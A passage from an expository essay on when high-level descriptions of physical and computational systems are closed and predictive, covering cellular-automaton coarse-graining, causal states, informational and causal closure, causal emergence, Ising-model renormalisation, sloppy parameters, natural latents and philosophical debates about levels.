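A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells that all change colour together at each step, according to one rule. In the elementary kind, the cells form a row, each cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 and sorted their behaviour into four classes, which range from rows that settle down to rows that look random or contain complicated moving structures. He argued that most of the rules with complicated behaviour are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding out what the row looks like after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps.

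In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether these rules have closed high-level descriptions. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a rule on the blocks that passes the commuting test exactly, with one high-level step for every N low-level steps. Since a block has only finitely many patterns, they didn't have to assume that the high-level variable should be an average or a majority vote.

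They searched in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of assigning black or white to the patterns. They stopped at four because the number of assignments, leaving out the two that give every pattern the same colour, rises from 65,534 for blocks of four to more than four billion for blocks of five. The other search began by treating two patterns as the same. If the block rule then gave different results for the same input, they treated those results as the same too, and continued until the rule was consistent or all the patterns had merged into one.

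Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work for these too.

Rule 146 shows how a random-looking row can have a simple high-level law. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Checking the patterns confirms that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. A long black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever is happening around it. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only when all three cells are black. A block is then black after three steps only if it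 and both neighbouring blocks were black before. This is rule 128, under which black regions steadily shrink. A small change inside a white block can cause differences that spread through the low-level row without limit, but they never affect the colours of the blocks. In pinball, by contrast, the growing errors soon change which disk the ball hits.

Other successes are less informative. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row, and no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. One of its coarse-grainings counts a block of five cells as black only if it contains a pattern that the rule can never produce, so every block is white after the first step and stays white. This description is closed and completely predictable, but it predicts only that one pattern won't appear again. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this case is trivial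 and offer a better one, a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its designers left part of its rule open, and one way of filling the gaps gives it a four-colour description that correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that complex physical systems can be predictable in practice because people usually want only coarse information. The results support this for some coarse questions, but they don't show that the question someone has about a complicated system will be one of them.

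Coarse-graining succeeds surprisingly often. By grouping cells into pairs, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained about a third of the 256 two-colour rules. A pair has four possible patterns, so a rule for pairs is in effect a four-colour rule. For comparison, they tried random four-colour rules and succeeded with about one in 16 million. They suggest that the rules for pairs are easier to coarse-grain because they are simpler. Each follows from a table of eight entries, so a short program can generate it, while a random four-colour rule needs a table of 64 unrelated entries. In further experiments, rules generated by shorter programs were easier to coarse-grain, but Israeli and Goldenfeld have no proof that this holds in general. If it does, closed descriptions may be common in the simple worlds that Solomonoff induction favours, even though its definition doesn't identify them.

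### Choosing the macrostates

The commuting test alone doesn't determine which description to use. The full list of microstates always passes, and so does a single macrostate that includes every microstate, because the system never leaves it. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* starts from the quantities that an observer can measure and wants to predict. The values of these quantities sort the microstates into groups. If past observations help predict future ones even when the observer knows the present values, the observer should divide the groups further, either by measuring something new or by keeping track of the past. Macrostates are the coarsest groups at which this process can stop.

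Shalizi and Moore define the stopping point by putting two histories of observations in the same *causal state* if both histories give the same probabilities for everything the observer might see later. The present causal state contains all the information in the past that is useful for prediction, and no coarser grouping of histories does.

Sometimes the causal states match the original observations, as they do for the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. A description of iron needs another variable, because iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier. Adding its present magnetisation removes this dependence on the past, much as adding the time since the last squeeze could for the rubber of a tennis ball. Observations can also include more detail than prediction needs. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up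 along a common direction, but turning a rod end to end changes nothing, so recording which end points up does not improve predictions.

On this account, people choose what to observe, and the physics then determines which macrostates they need. The account also explains how several levels can be right about one system, since each description can be closed for its own question. The density of a fluid at each point is more detail than someone needs to predict only the total, but the total is rarely enough to predict the density at each point.

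Shalizi and Moore also compare how efficiently each level predicts itself. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are still informative about the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and about half of them are informative about the microstate a nanosecond later. This comparison understates the energy's advantage, because its time step is a million times longer. With nanosecond steps the energy's efficiency would be close to 1, and with millisecond steps the microstate's would be close to 0. The microstate contains far more information in total, but a smaller share of it helps predict the microstate at the next step.

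The best prediction from past observations can still be worse than a prediction from the microstate. Suppose the chain that leaves A with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and doesn't switch between a₁ and a₂ while inside, is equally likely to enter A at either one. An observer who sees only A and B does best by counting the steps since the system entered A. Each count gives a different chance of leaving, so the observer needs infinitely many causal states for a system with three microstates, and still predicts less well than someone who can tell a₁ from a₂. Shalizi and Moore say that the causal states of a coarse observation can't be finer than the states of a closed low-level description. That is right when a microstate determines its own past, as in classical mechanics, but not for this chain, because its low-level law involves chance. Rosas and colleagues give a similar counterexample.

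For some purposes, the observer's best prediction is enough. In 2025 Rosas and two co-authors applied this idea to *world models*, simulated environments in which people can test an artificial agent before it acts in the real world. Suppose that a robot can draw the next card from a shuffled deck or put all the cards back and reshuffle, and that its camera shows only whether a card is red or black. A full simulation would have to track which of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ arrangements the deck is in. But a model can give the robot exactly the right probabilities by storing only how many red and black cards have come up since the last shuffle, and there are just 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs of counts. This model isn't closed, since anyone who knew the arrangement could name the next colour, but the robot could never detect the difference. They also show that the smallest model of this kind, one that stores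 only what an observer could learn, depends only on the agent's possible actions and observations, so two agents with the same sensors and actions would need the same distinctions to predict the deck even if they pictured it very differently.

### Closure in the sense of Rosas and colleagues

Rosas and colleagues define when a high-level description can predict on its own by comparing two ideal predictors of the high-level future. One is given only the high-level past, and the other is given the whole low-level past. The description has *informational closure* if the low-level past adds no information about the high-level future beyond what the high-level past provides. Each predictor also sorts its possible pasts into as few groups as possible without making its predictions worse. The description has *causal closure* if both predictors end up with the same groups. Rosas and colleagues prove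 that each kind of closure implies the other, although causal closure sounds more demanding.

Both conditions let the high-level predictor use its whole past, so the cork in the harbour meets them. The cork's last two positions predict its motion perfectly, although its present position alone does not.

A third condition, *computational closure*, holds if we can get the high-level predictor's groups by merging the groups of an ideal predictor of the low-level future. Rosas and colleagues prove that a causally closed description is also computationally closed, as long as the coarse-graining map uses only the present microstate. But a computationally closed description may not be causally closed. The four-state chain that looks like coin flips is computationally closed because its high-level predictor has just one group, which we get by merging all the low-level groups. It isn't causally closed,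 because knowing the microstate would improve predictions of the high-level future.

The box of four numbered particles is a simple case of full closure. Suppose that at each step someone picks one particle at random and moves it to the other half with probability q. With two particles on the left, the chance that the left side loses one is 2/4 × q, whichever two they are. All six microstates with that count therefore give the same probabilities for the next count, and the same reasoning works for every other count. Physicists call this the Ehrenfest model, and Rosas and colleagues use it with any number of particles. Closure here depends on the particles being alike. If particle 1 were stuck in place, a count of one could fall to zero only if the particle on the left was not particle 1. The description would then have to include the position of particle 1.

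A closed description takes much less computation to run than a fully detailed one. Rosas and colleagues mention simulations of refugees moving between camps, in which a person's chance of moving depends only on the places involved. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each camp forms a closed description, so the simulation can track these numbers instead of individuals. It then needs about as much computation for a million people as for a thousand, and its forecasts for the camps are as accurate as if it had tracked everyone.

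Informational closure has trivial cases, as the commuting test does. If part of a system is pure noise, a description of only that part is closed because the noise can't be predicted from either level. Rosas and colleagues handle this by looking at what each closed description computes. A predictor of pure noise has a single group and needs no memory, so their method classes it with the description that has only one macrostate. The method also counts two descriptions as one level if they record the same process in different terms.

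They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to data from large systems, because estimating the ideal predictors takes so much of it. They also note that most coarse-grainings of a memoryless system are not memoryless. Israeli and Goldenfeld's success is consistent with this, since they tried thousands of maps for each rule and needed only one to work.

### Interventions

A description that predicts well may still be useless for deciding what to change. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, explains causal closure as the ability to control a system at the high level without knowing anything about the lower one. Its example is a computer, where changing the software reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons are doing. But the formal definition of causal closure uses only the probabilities of what follows what. Rosas and colleagues warn that these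 probabilities are a reliable guide to interventions only if the low-level description leaves out nothing relevant.

Total cholesterol is the standard example of what can go wrong, and it goes back to Spirtes and Scheines, who discussed it in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). The total in a blood test consists mainly of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. High LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while high HDL goes with a lower risk. Suppose, as a crude model, that the risk rises and falls with a score equal to LDL minus HDL. A person with 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 180 and a score of 80. If someone sets the total to 200 by adding 20 units of LDL, the score rises to 100. If they add 20 units of HDL instead, the total is again 200, but the score falls to 60. (Most drugs that raise HDL have not reduced heart disease in trials, so the second score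 may really stay near 80, but the two results would still differ.)

Setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect because the high-level description doesn't specify how to do it. The total can still help with prediction in a population where LDL and HDL vary together in a stable way. Setting the count in the box of particles to two is unambiguous, because the probabilities for all later counts are the same whichever two particles someone puts on the left.

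*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) extends the commuting test to interventions. It keeps the usual coarse-graining map for outcomes and adds a second map, which turns each permitted low-level intervention into a high-level one. One can intervene at the low level and coarse-grain the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it in the high-level model. The high-level model passes if both methods give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention.

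Whether total cholesterol passes depends on which interventions are permitted. If the only available intervention were a diet that raised LDL by three units for every unit of HDL, each extra unit of total cholesterol would raise the score by half a unit. The total would be a usable causal variable for changes made by this diet, though not for a drug that acted on LDL alone. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that unrelated models can pass too easily if the permitted interventions and background probabilities can be chosen freely. They require the models to agree whatever the background probabilities are, and they derive the translation of interventions from the coarse-graining map. In their strong version, the high-level model must also handle every intervention that can be stated in its own variables. Total cholesterol fails because both ways of reaching 200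 translate into the same high-level intervention but have different effects.

The strict version suits someone who wants a high-level model that is safe to use for any purpose. A doctor with one treatment can reasonably use the weaker version, as long as the claim includes the list of permitted interventions, just as the claim about the tennis ball included the range of drop heights.

### Causal emergence

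Adding the microstate to a closed description does not improve predictions of that description's future. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that a high-level description can contain more information about causes and effects than the complete low-level one, which he calls *causal emergence*. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), he measures this with *effective information*, the number of bits that a system's current state gives about its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often.

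In one of his examples, a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays as it is. If the experimenter chooses each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the chosen state removes all of this uncertainty if it is the fourth, but leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if it is one of the others. The average left over is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

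We can group the three shuffling states as A and call the fixed state B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, the choice gives exactly 1 bit of information about the next state. The high-level description appears to have gained 0.19 bits.

The gain comes from a change in the experiment. Choosing the four microstates equally often means choosing A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The high-level calculation uses one half and one half. If we keep the proportions the same at both levels, the difference disappears:

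| How often the experimenter chooses A and B | Information from the microstate | Information from the macrostate |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, the experimenter chooses each of the three shuffling states one sixth of the time. The two levels tie in both rows because the grouping is closed, meaning that the shuffling erases any record of which of the three states came first.

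The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this criticism in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In his example of eight states, the first seven lead to state 1 and the eighth stays as it is. Grouping the first seven together raises effective information from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, again because the proportions change, from 7/8 and 1/8 to equal shares. Aaronson argues that if the proportions matched, the microstate would always give at least as much information about the future as the macrostate, since anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate. He still accepts high-level causes, such as an itch making him scratch his nose, and thinks that people who believe everything is made of particles have never had reason to deny them.

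Hoel had anticipated part of the objection. In a passage from his paper that Aaronson quotes, Hoel writes that the experimenter's choice of interventions reveals a causal structure that already exists, and that nature might also drive a system evenly across macrostates. Aaronson answers that nature might just as well drive it in many other ways, so a comparison between levels should use the same way of driving the system for both. Hoel then wrote a five-page reply, which Aaronson posted, noting that he stood by his criticism.

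Hoel's comparison with a communication channel is a better argument for his side. Engineers measure a channel by the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs. For the four-state system that maximum is 1 bit, but an experimenter who sets the system to each microstate equally often gets only 0.81 bits. Thinking in terms of A and B leads to a better choice of interventions, which is a good practical reason to experiment at the high level. But the maximum is the same at both levels, so the microstate description isn't missing any information.

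In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revised the theory to treat the levels of a system as slices of a single larger object and to identify what each level adds to the others. He bases the new measure of causation on how reliably causes lead to their effects and how specifically effects point back to their causes. Reliability gives the high-level description an advantage that doesn't depend on changing the interventions. However often the experimenter chooses each state, A and B each have a certain successor, while each of the three shuffling states has three possible ones. But the only uncertainty at the low level is which of the three states comes next, and the high-level description is more reliable because it doesn't predict that. Aaronson's point still holds for any question both levels can answer, because the microstate gives at least as much information about the next macrostate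 as the present macrostate does.

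## Finding which low-level details can be ignored

The commuting test checks a high-level description that someone has already proposed. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to try thousands of maps to find ones that passed, and nobody could do that for a litre of air. For some systems, though, we can find the high-level variables by calculating which details stop mattering as we describe the system more coarsely.

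### Removing every other spin

The *Ising model* is a simple model of a magnet. In one dimension it is a long row of *spins*, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to line up. A number K, the *coupling*, measures how strong this tendency is. It is large in a cold magnet and small in a hot one. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the spins, the probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to

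exp(K × (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)).

Each product is 1 if the two neighbours agree and −1 if they don't. With K = 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

*Renormalisation* means removing some of the low-level detail, working out what law the rest obeys, and repeating. Here we can remove every second spin. Spin 2 appears in only two of the products, s₁s₂ and s₂s₃. To leave it out, we add up the probabilities for its two possible values:

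exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃)).

If spins 1 and 3 disagree, this is 2. If they agree, it is 2 cosh 2K, where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. Now suppose that spin 2 had never existed and that spins 1 and 3 had a direct coupling K′. Agreement would then be e^(2K′) times as probable as disagreement. The two pictures match if

e^(2K′) = cosh 2K.

Since tanh x = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), it follows that

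tanh K′ = (cosh 2K − 1)/(cosh 2K + 1) = 2 sinh² K / 2 cosh² K = tanh² K.

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. If K = 1, then tanh K = 0.762, its square is 0.580, and K′ is 0.66. We can repeat the step as often as we like:

| Rounds | Spins that remain | K | tanh K | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1.000 | 0.762 | 88.1% |
| 1 | every 2nd | 0.663 | 0.580 | 79.0% |
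| 2 | every 4th | 0.350 | 0.336 | 66.8% |
| 3 | every 8th | 0.114 | 0.113 | 55.7% |
| 4 | every 16th | 0.013 | 0.013 | 50.6% |

After four rounds, the remaining spins behave almost like independent coin flips. A chain that starts at K = 2 takes longer, reaching K = 0.96 after three rounds and then following nearly the same path as the first chain.

Two different chains can also become identical. If the couplings along the chain alternate between a and b, the same calculation gives tanh K′ = tanh a × tanh b. With a = 2 and b = 0.696, the product is 0.964 × 0.602 = 0.580, so after one round this chain has the same coupling, 0.66, as the chain in the table. Someone who sees only every second spin could not tell the two chains apart, however much data they collected.

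### Universality

A one-dimensional chain always ends up as independent spins as we look more coarsely. On a two-dimensional square grid, the outcome depends on the starting coupling. Below a critical value of about 0.44, the coupling again weakens towards zero. Above it, the coupling grows, and most of the spins line up. Exactly at the critical value, the coupling stays the same, and the grid contains patches of aligned spins of every size. The calculation is also messier than for the chain, because removing spins from a grid creates new couplings between more distant spins and among groups of them.

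Physicists deal with this by tracking all the couplings together. Near the critical point, they can divide any small change in the couplings into components that each grow or shrink at a steady rate. When we look b times more coarsely, a component is multiplied by bʸ, where y is fixed for each component. In the two-dimensional Ising model, only two components grow: the difference from the critical temperature, with y = 1, and an applied magnetic field, with y = 15/8. Physicists call the growing components *relevant* and the shrinking ones *irrelevant*. If an irrelevant component has y = −2, then at a scale 1,000 times coarser it counts for a millionth as much as before, while a difference in temperature counts for 1,000 times as much.

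As a result, systems with different parts and different forces between them follow the same large-scale law if their few relevant components match. This is called *universality*. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) note in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that the Ising model gives the right statistics for fluctuations in magnets, in fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and in pairs of liquids near the point where they begin to mix. The model's spins are nothing like the molecules in a fluid, but near the critical point this difference doesn't affect the large-scale pattern.

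The full procedure works for few systems. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) notes that it usually works only for those that come to look the same at every scale, or that have a related symmetry.

### Parameters that stop mattering

A coarse-graining map groups together different states of one system, which *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls *state-space compression*. By contrast, the two Ising chains that become identical differ in their laws. The paper uses *parameter-space compression* for cases in which large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the numbers in the low-level law. Someone predicting the bounce of a tennis ball relies on both kinds, because they don't need to know where the atoms are, and the forces between rubber molecules matter only through their effect on the springiness e.

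Machta and colleagues measured the second kind. For a model with several parameters, they calculated how easily someone could tell from data that the parameters had changed slightly. The tool for this is the *Fisher information matrix*. If the parameters change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the difference in the model's predictions is

the sum of g_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of parameters,

where the numbers g_ij make up the matrix. The matrix has one *eigenvalue* for each of a set of independent combinations of the parameters. A large eigenvalue means that a small change in that combination visibly alters the predictions, and the combination is then *stiff*. A combination with a tiny eigenvalue is *sloppy*. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, measuring that combination equally well takes about 100 times as much data.

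Their simplest system is a particle that hops along a row of sites. At each step it stays where it is or moves one to three sites left or right, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possible outcome. If someone starts many particles at the same site and counts how many are at each site after one step, the counts give all seven parameters directly. All seven eigenvalues are then equal, and no parameter matters more than any other.

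This changes if the observer waits. Suppose one particle makes all seven jumps with equal probability, while another never jumps exactly two sites and makes each of the other five jumps with probability 1/5. Both have an average jump of zero and an average squared jump of 4. After one step, the chance of finding the particle two sites to the right of its start is 14% for the first particle and zero for the second. After 100 steps, it is 1.98% for both, with a difference of less than one part in 2,000. By then the particles have typically moved about 20 sites, and the probability of finding them at a given site depends on the original parameters almost entirely through the average squared jump.

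Machta and colleagues worked out how each eigenvalue changes with the number of steps, t, when the particles have no overall drift:

| What the combination changes | Eigenvalue is proportional to | Change from 10 to 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift to one side | t^(1/2) | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller |
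| Lopsidedness of the spread | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Weight of the tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times smaller |

The usual equation for diffusion contains only the quantities in the first three rows of the table. It can leave out the rest because lopsidedness always becomes harder to detect than the rate of spreading, and the rate of spreading can't be zero if the particles hop at random. For the same reason, nobody can work out the angle between the bonds in a water molecule by watching something diffuse in water, and describing the diffusion doesn't require knowing the angle.

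They did the same for an Ising model on a 64 by 64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters, one for the magnetic field and 12 for couplings between nearby spins. They repeatedly discarded half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern and calculated how much information the remaining spins gave about the original parameters. Discarding data can't make any eigenvalue larger, but the two largest, which correspond to the field and to the distance from the critical temperature, hardly shrank. The others fell by factors of about 2, 8 or 32 each time, in line with renormalisation theory. We would expect a factor of 2 just from halving the number of spins, but an eigenvalue that falls by a factor of 32 each time is about a million times smaller after four rounds.

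Machta and colleagues find a similar range of eigenvalues in models from other fields, including a model of signalling inside cells, one of radioactive decay and an artificial neural network. The eigenvalues extend down to a ten-billionth of the largest, so some combinations of parameters would take ten billion times as much data to measure as others. A biologist can therefore make good predictions with a model even if many of its parameters are badly wrong, as long as the stiff combinations are right.

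However, a parameter is sloppy only relative to a set of observations. Machta and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues need not span such a range if biologists design experiments to measure one parameter at a time. More generally, *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* argues that there is no natural way to say whether two settings of the parameters are close together until someone specifies what to observe. In the hopping model and the Ising model, the eigenvalues spread out because observers look at times much longer than a single hop or distances much larger than the spacing between spins. Many biological models are sloppy without such a gap between scales, but nobody has a systematic way to derive the simpler model from the detailed one.

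### Natural latents

Renormalisation requires knowing the low-level law. Someone who has only observations, or who wants to know whether other people would arrive at the same high-level variables, needs another method. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, who also described the exercise with the ramp and the cup, suggest looking for a summary that separate parts of a system share. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two parts of what someone observes. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

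- Mediation: once we know the latent, knowing X₁ does not help us predict X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled into equilibrium in a closed container. Each small region of the gas contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in another, provided the two regions are not too close together. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

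The parts can also be the same system at different times. In Hoel's system of four states, the system moves at random among three of the states, but if it starts in the fourth it stays there. You can tell which group the system is in from either its present state or its next state. Given the group, the two states are independent, so the group is exactly a natural latent. A closed description isn't always a natural latent. The future of the tide in the harbour can be predicted perfectly from the present tide, but the tide is not a natural latent between successive observations of the harbour, because the position of the cork also carries over.

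Wentworth and Lorell's main result is about two people, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the observations but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so they share all the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too.

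Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁. We must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so we must be able to work out Alice's latent from X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are called redundancy.

Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. He might track every molecule in the gas, while she uses only the temperature. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values. Wentworth and Lorell hope to use this result to say when a scientific concept will survive a change of theory, or when people and AI systems can translate each other's concepts.

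The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into parts, and it requires both of their latents to satisfy mediation. Alice must also have a natural latent to begin with, and often there isn't one. For example, in the chain with K = 1, either of two neighbouring spins can be up or down whichever way the other points. The only thing we can work out with certainty from either one alone is therefore a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the spins independent.

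This example doesn't have a good approximate natural latent either. If we use spin 1 as the latent, someone who sees only spin 2 still has 0.53 bits of uncertainty about spin 1. If we use a constant, the 0.47 bits of information that the spins share remain unexplained. By contrast, in a two-dimensional grid with a coupling well above 0.44, any large block shows which way most of the spins point. Given that direction, distant blocks share almost no other information, so the direction is approximately a natural latent.

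Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the result. In their example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so dividing a long record into two halves is usually better than treating every flip as a part.

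Redundancy is a strict requirement. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goosebumps on cold days, and once you have seen either, you learn nothing more about the temperature from the other. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature isn't a strict natural latent. But a coarser variable, whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror, may be. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that whenever a looser latent like the temperature exists, so does a strict one of roughly similar quality. One step of their 2025 proof turned out to be invalid. They announced a new proof in August 2026, but it still allows a large increase in error.

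### Details that persist

These methods find details whose effects fade, but some details keep mattering. In pinball, the starting position is extremely stiff for predicting which disk the ball will hit, and it becomes stiffer with every collision until the prediction fails. This kind of instability can also help a coarse description. Wentworth and Lorell rely on chaotic motion to make distant regions of a gas independent given the temperature. Chaos quickly erases most of the differences that could affect an average, even though it makes the path of a single molecule harder to predict.

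A system can also store a small detail that affects its behaviour much later. The Ising model can't represent this because it gives only the probabilities of arrangements, not how one arrangement changes into the next. Real iron stores such a detail by staying magnetised, so a closed description of it has to include its magnetisation.

Living things provide more extreme cases. Sickle-cell disease comes from a change to a single letter of one gene, in a genome of about three billion letters. Averaging over a fertilised egg would remove that change. Looking for natural latents between two regions of the egg could miss it too, because most regions contain no copy of the gene. But if the two parts are the egg and the adult that grows from it, both contain the altered gene, and a natural latent between them would have to include it. So the method can find a detail that persists, but only if someone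 chooses the parts with the later outcome in mind.

### Whether levels belong to the world

Philosophers draw different conclusions from the fact that some details can be ignored. In the 2008 essay *Reductionism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that levels belong only to our maps of the world, and that reality itself has only the most basic level. A computer model of the airflow around a Boeing 747 may contain nothing that stands for a quark, but the aircraft is still made of quarks. He claims that a model of all those quarks would predict the flight better, though it would take impossibly long to run. It would include the facts about wings and lift without having a separate entry for either. Engineers need such entries because they can't compute with quarks.

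Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that nobody can test whether a quark model of a 747 would be more accurate. Another asked how anyone knows there is a most basic level. A third said something in the real world must make these maps possible, and mentioned the hidden variables that make "naive Bayes" work. Naive Bayes is a classification method that treats an object's features as independent once we know what kind of object it is, which is the same idea as mediation.

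The third objection is the most important here. Renormalisation is consistent with Yudkowsky's thesis that the laws of physics contain no separate causes for wings or lift. But the thesis doesn't imply that levels depend only on us, because whether a coarse description is closed is a fact about the system, even if nobody ever uses the description. For example, people choose to look at every second spin in an Ising chain, but those spins form another Ising chain, with tanh K′ = tanh² K, whether or not anyone looks at them.

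Jerry Fodor defended the sciences above physics much more strongly. His 1974 paper *Special Sciences* replied to Oppenheim and Putnam's hopes for a unified science. His best-known example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a ledger, which have no interesting physical property in common. Every payment is a physical event, but Fodor argued that the law doesn't correspond to any law of physics, because physics has no category that matches "money". In a later paper he admitted that he didn't know why such varied physical arrangements should obey the same simple high-level laws.

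Magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points because nearly all the differences between them shrink at large scales and can be ignored. Physicists call this universality. It supports Fodor's claim that one high-level law can apply to very different materials. But it weakens the idea that such laws are independent of physics, since physicists use renormalisation to derive this shared behaviour from the low-level laws. Nobody has a way to apply renormalisation to an economy, so it is unknown whether something similar explains Gresham's law.

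Barry Loewer used Fodor's question as the title of a 2009 paper, *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* His answer combines the basic laws of motion with the assumptions that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy and that the probability over the microstates in that macrostate was uniform. Together these give a probability to every statement about the later universe, including statements about money. On this view, a regularity in economics is a law if physics makes it highly probable under the right conditions, so no extra laws are needed. This extends the reasoning about the bouncing ball, which also relied on a probability over microstates. However, the probability is a separate assumption, and nobody can carry out the derivation for anything as complicated as a payment.

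Suppose that someone calculated the path of every particle through every payment in history, starting from one initial microstate, and found that Gresham's law held each time. They would have an explanation of each payment, but the pattern could still look like luck. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, Harjit Bhogal argues, roughly, that coincidences do have explanations, but only ones that are too fine-grained. If so, a high-level regularity is more than a coincidence only if it has an explanation that doesn't depend on the exact microstate. Loewer's probabilities can provide one, because they imply that almost any other microstate would have led to the same regularity. Renormalisation provides one that also covers changes in the low-level law. On this account, high-level regularities exist because many low-level differences cancel or shrink, but neither explanation shows why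 the basic laws let them do so.

Another approach counts a high-level thing as real if it is useful enough for describing the world. Daniel Dennett developed this idea using the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A "glider" is a pattern of five "on" cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it moves 1,000 cells along the diagonal in 4,000 steps. Computing this cell by cell on a 2,000 by 2,000 grid would take 16 billion updates. Dennett counts the glider as a *real pattern* because describing the grid in terms of gliders saves so much computation.

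Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, keeps the idea but requires a real pattern to do more than save effort. It must be indispensable to generalisations that support predictions about new cases. Ladyman also thinks the Game of Life is misleading in some ways. Its grid is an obvious bottom level, while our best-confirmed physics is known to be incomplete. If only the objects of fundamental physics were real, we could not yet say what exists. A glider also appears in only one kind of data, whereas real objects appear in several. For example, geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale evidence from rocks and fossils, and eventually accepted the plates because of magnetic measurements of the ocean floor. This resembles redundancy, since different kinds of evidence lead to the same plates.

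On Ladyman's view, what exists depends on scale, but not on anyone's opinion. The gas laws are a real pattern for a litre of air, but not for a few molecules in a huge container, because so few molecules don't make up a gas. Even for the litre of air, Boyle's law (pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature) is approximate, and it holds only if the volume changes slowly. Yudkowsky could accept all this and still say that the patterns are summaries of what the particles do. He and Ladyman disagree mainly about whether there is a bottom level and whether only that level should be called real, and no prediction about a gas depends on the answer.

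James Woodward calls high-level variables autonomous with respect to some effect if, once their values are fixed, further changes to the low-level details make no difference to that effect. He calls this *conditional irrelevance*. If we fix the temperature and volume of a gas, then rearranging its molecules in almost any way leaves the pressure the same. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition for heart disease, because the mix of LDL and HDL still matters once the total is fixed. High-level variables can meet the condition even if they are reducible. Physicists can derive the behaviour of pressure from the motion of molecules, and the derivation shows why the details are irrelevant.

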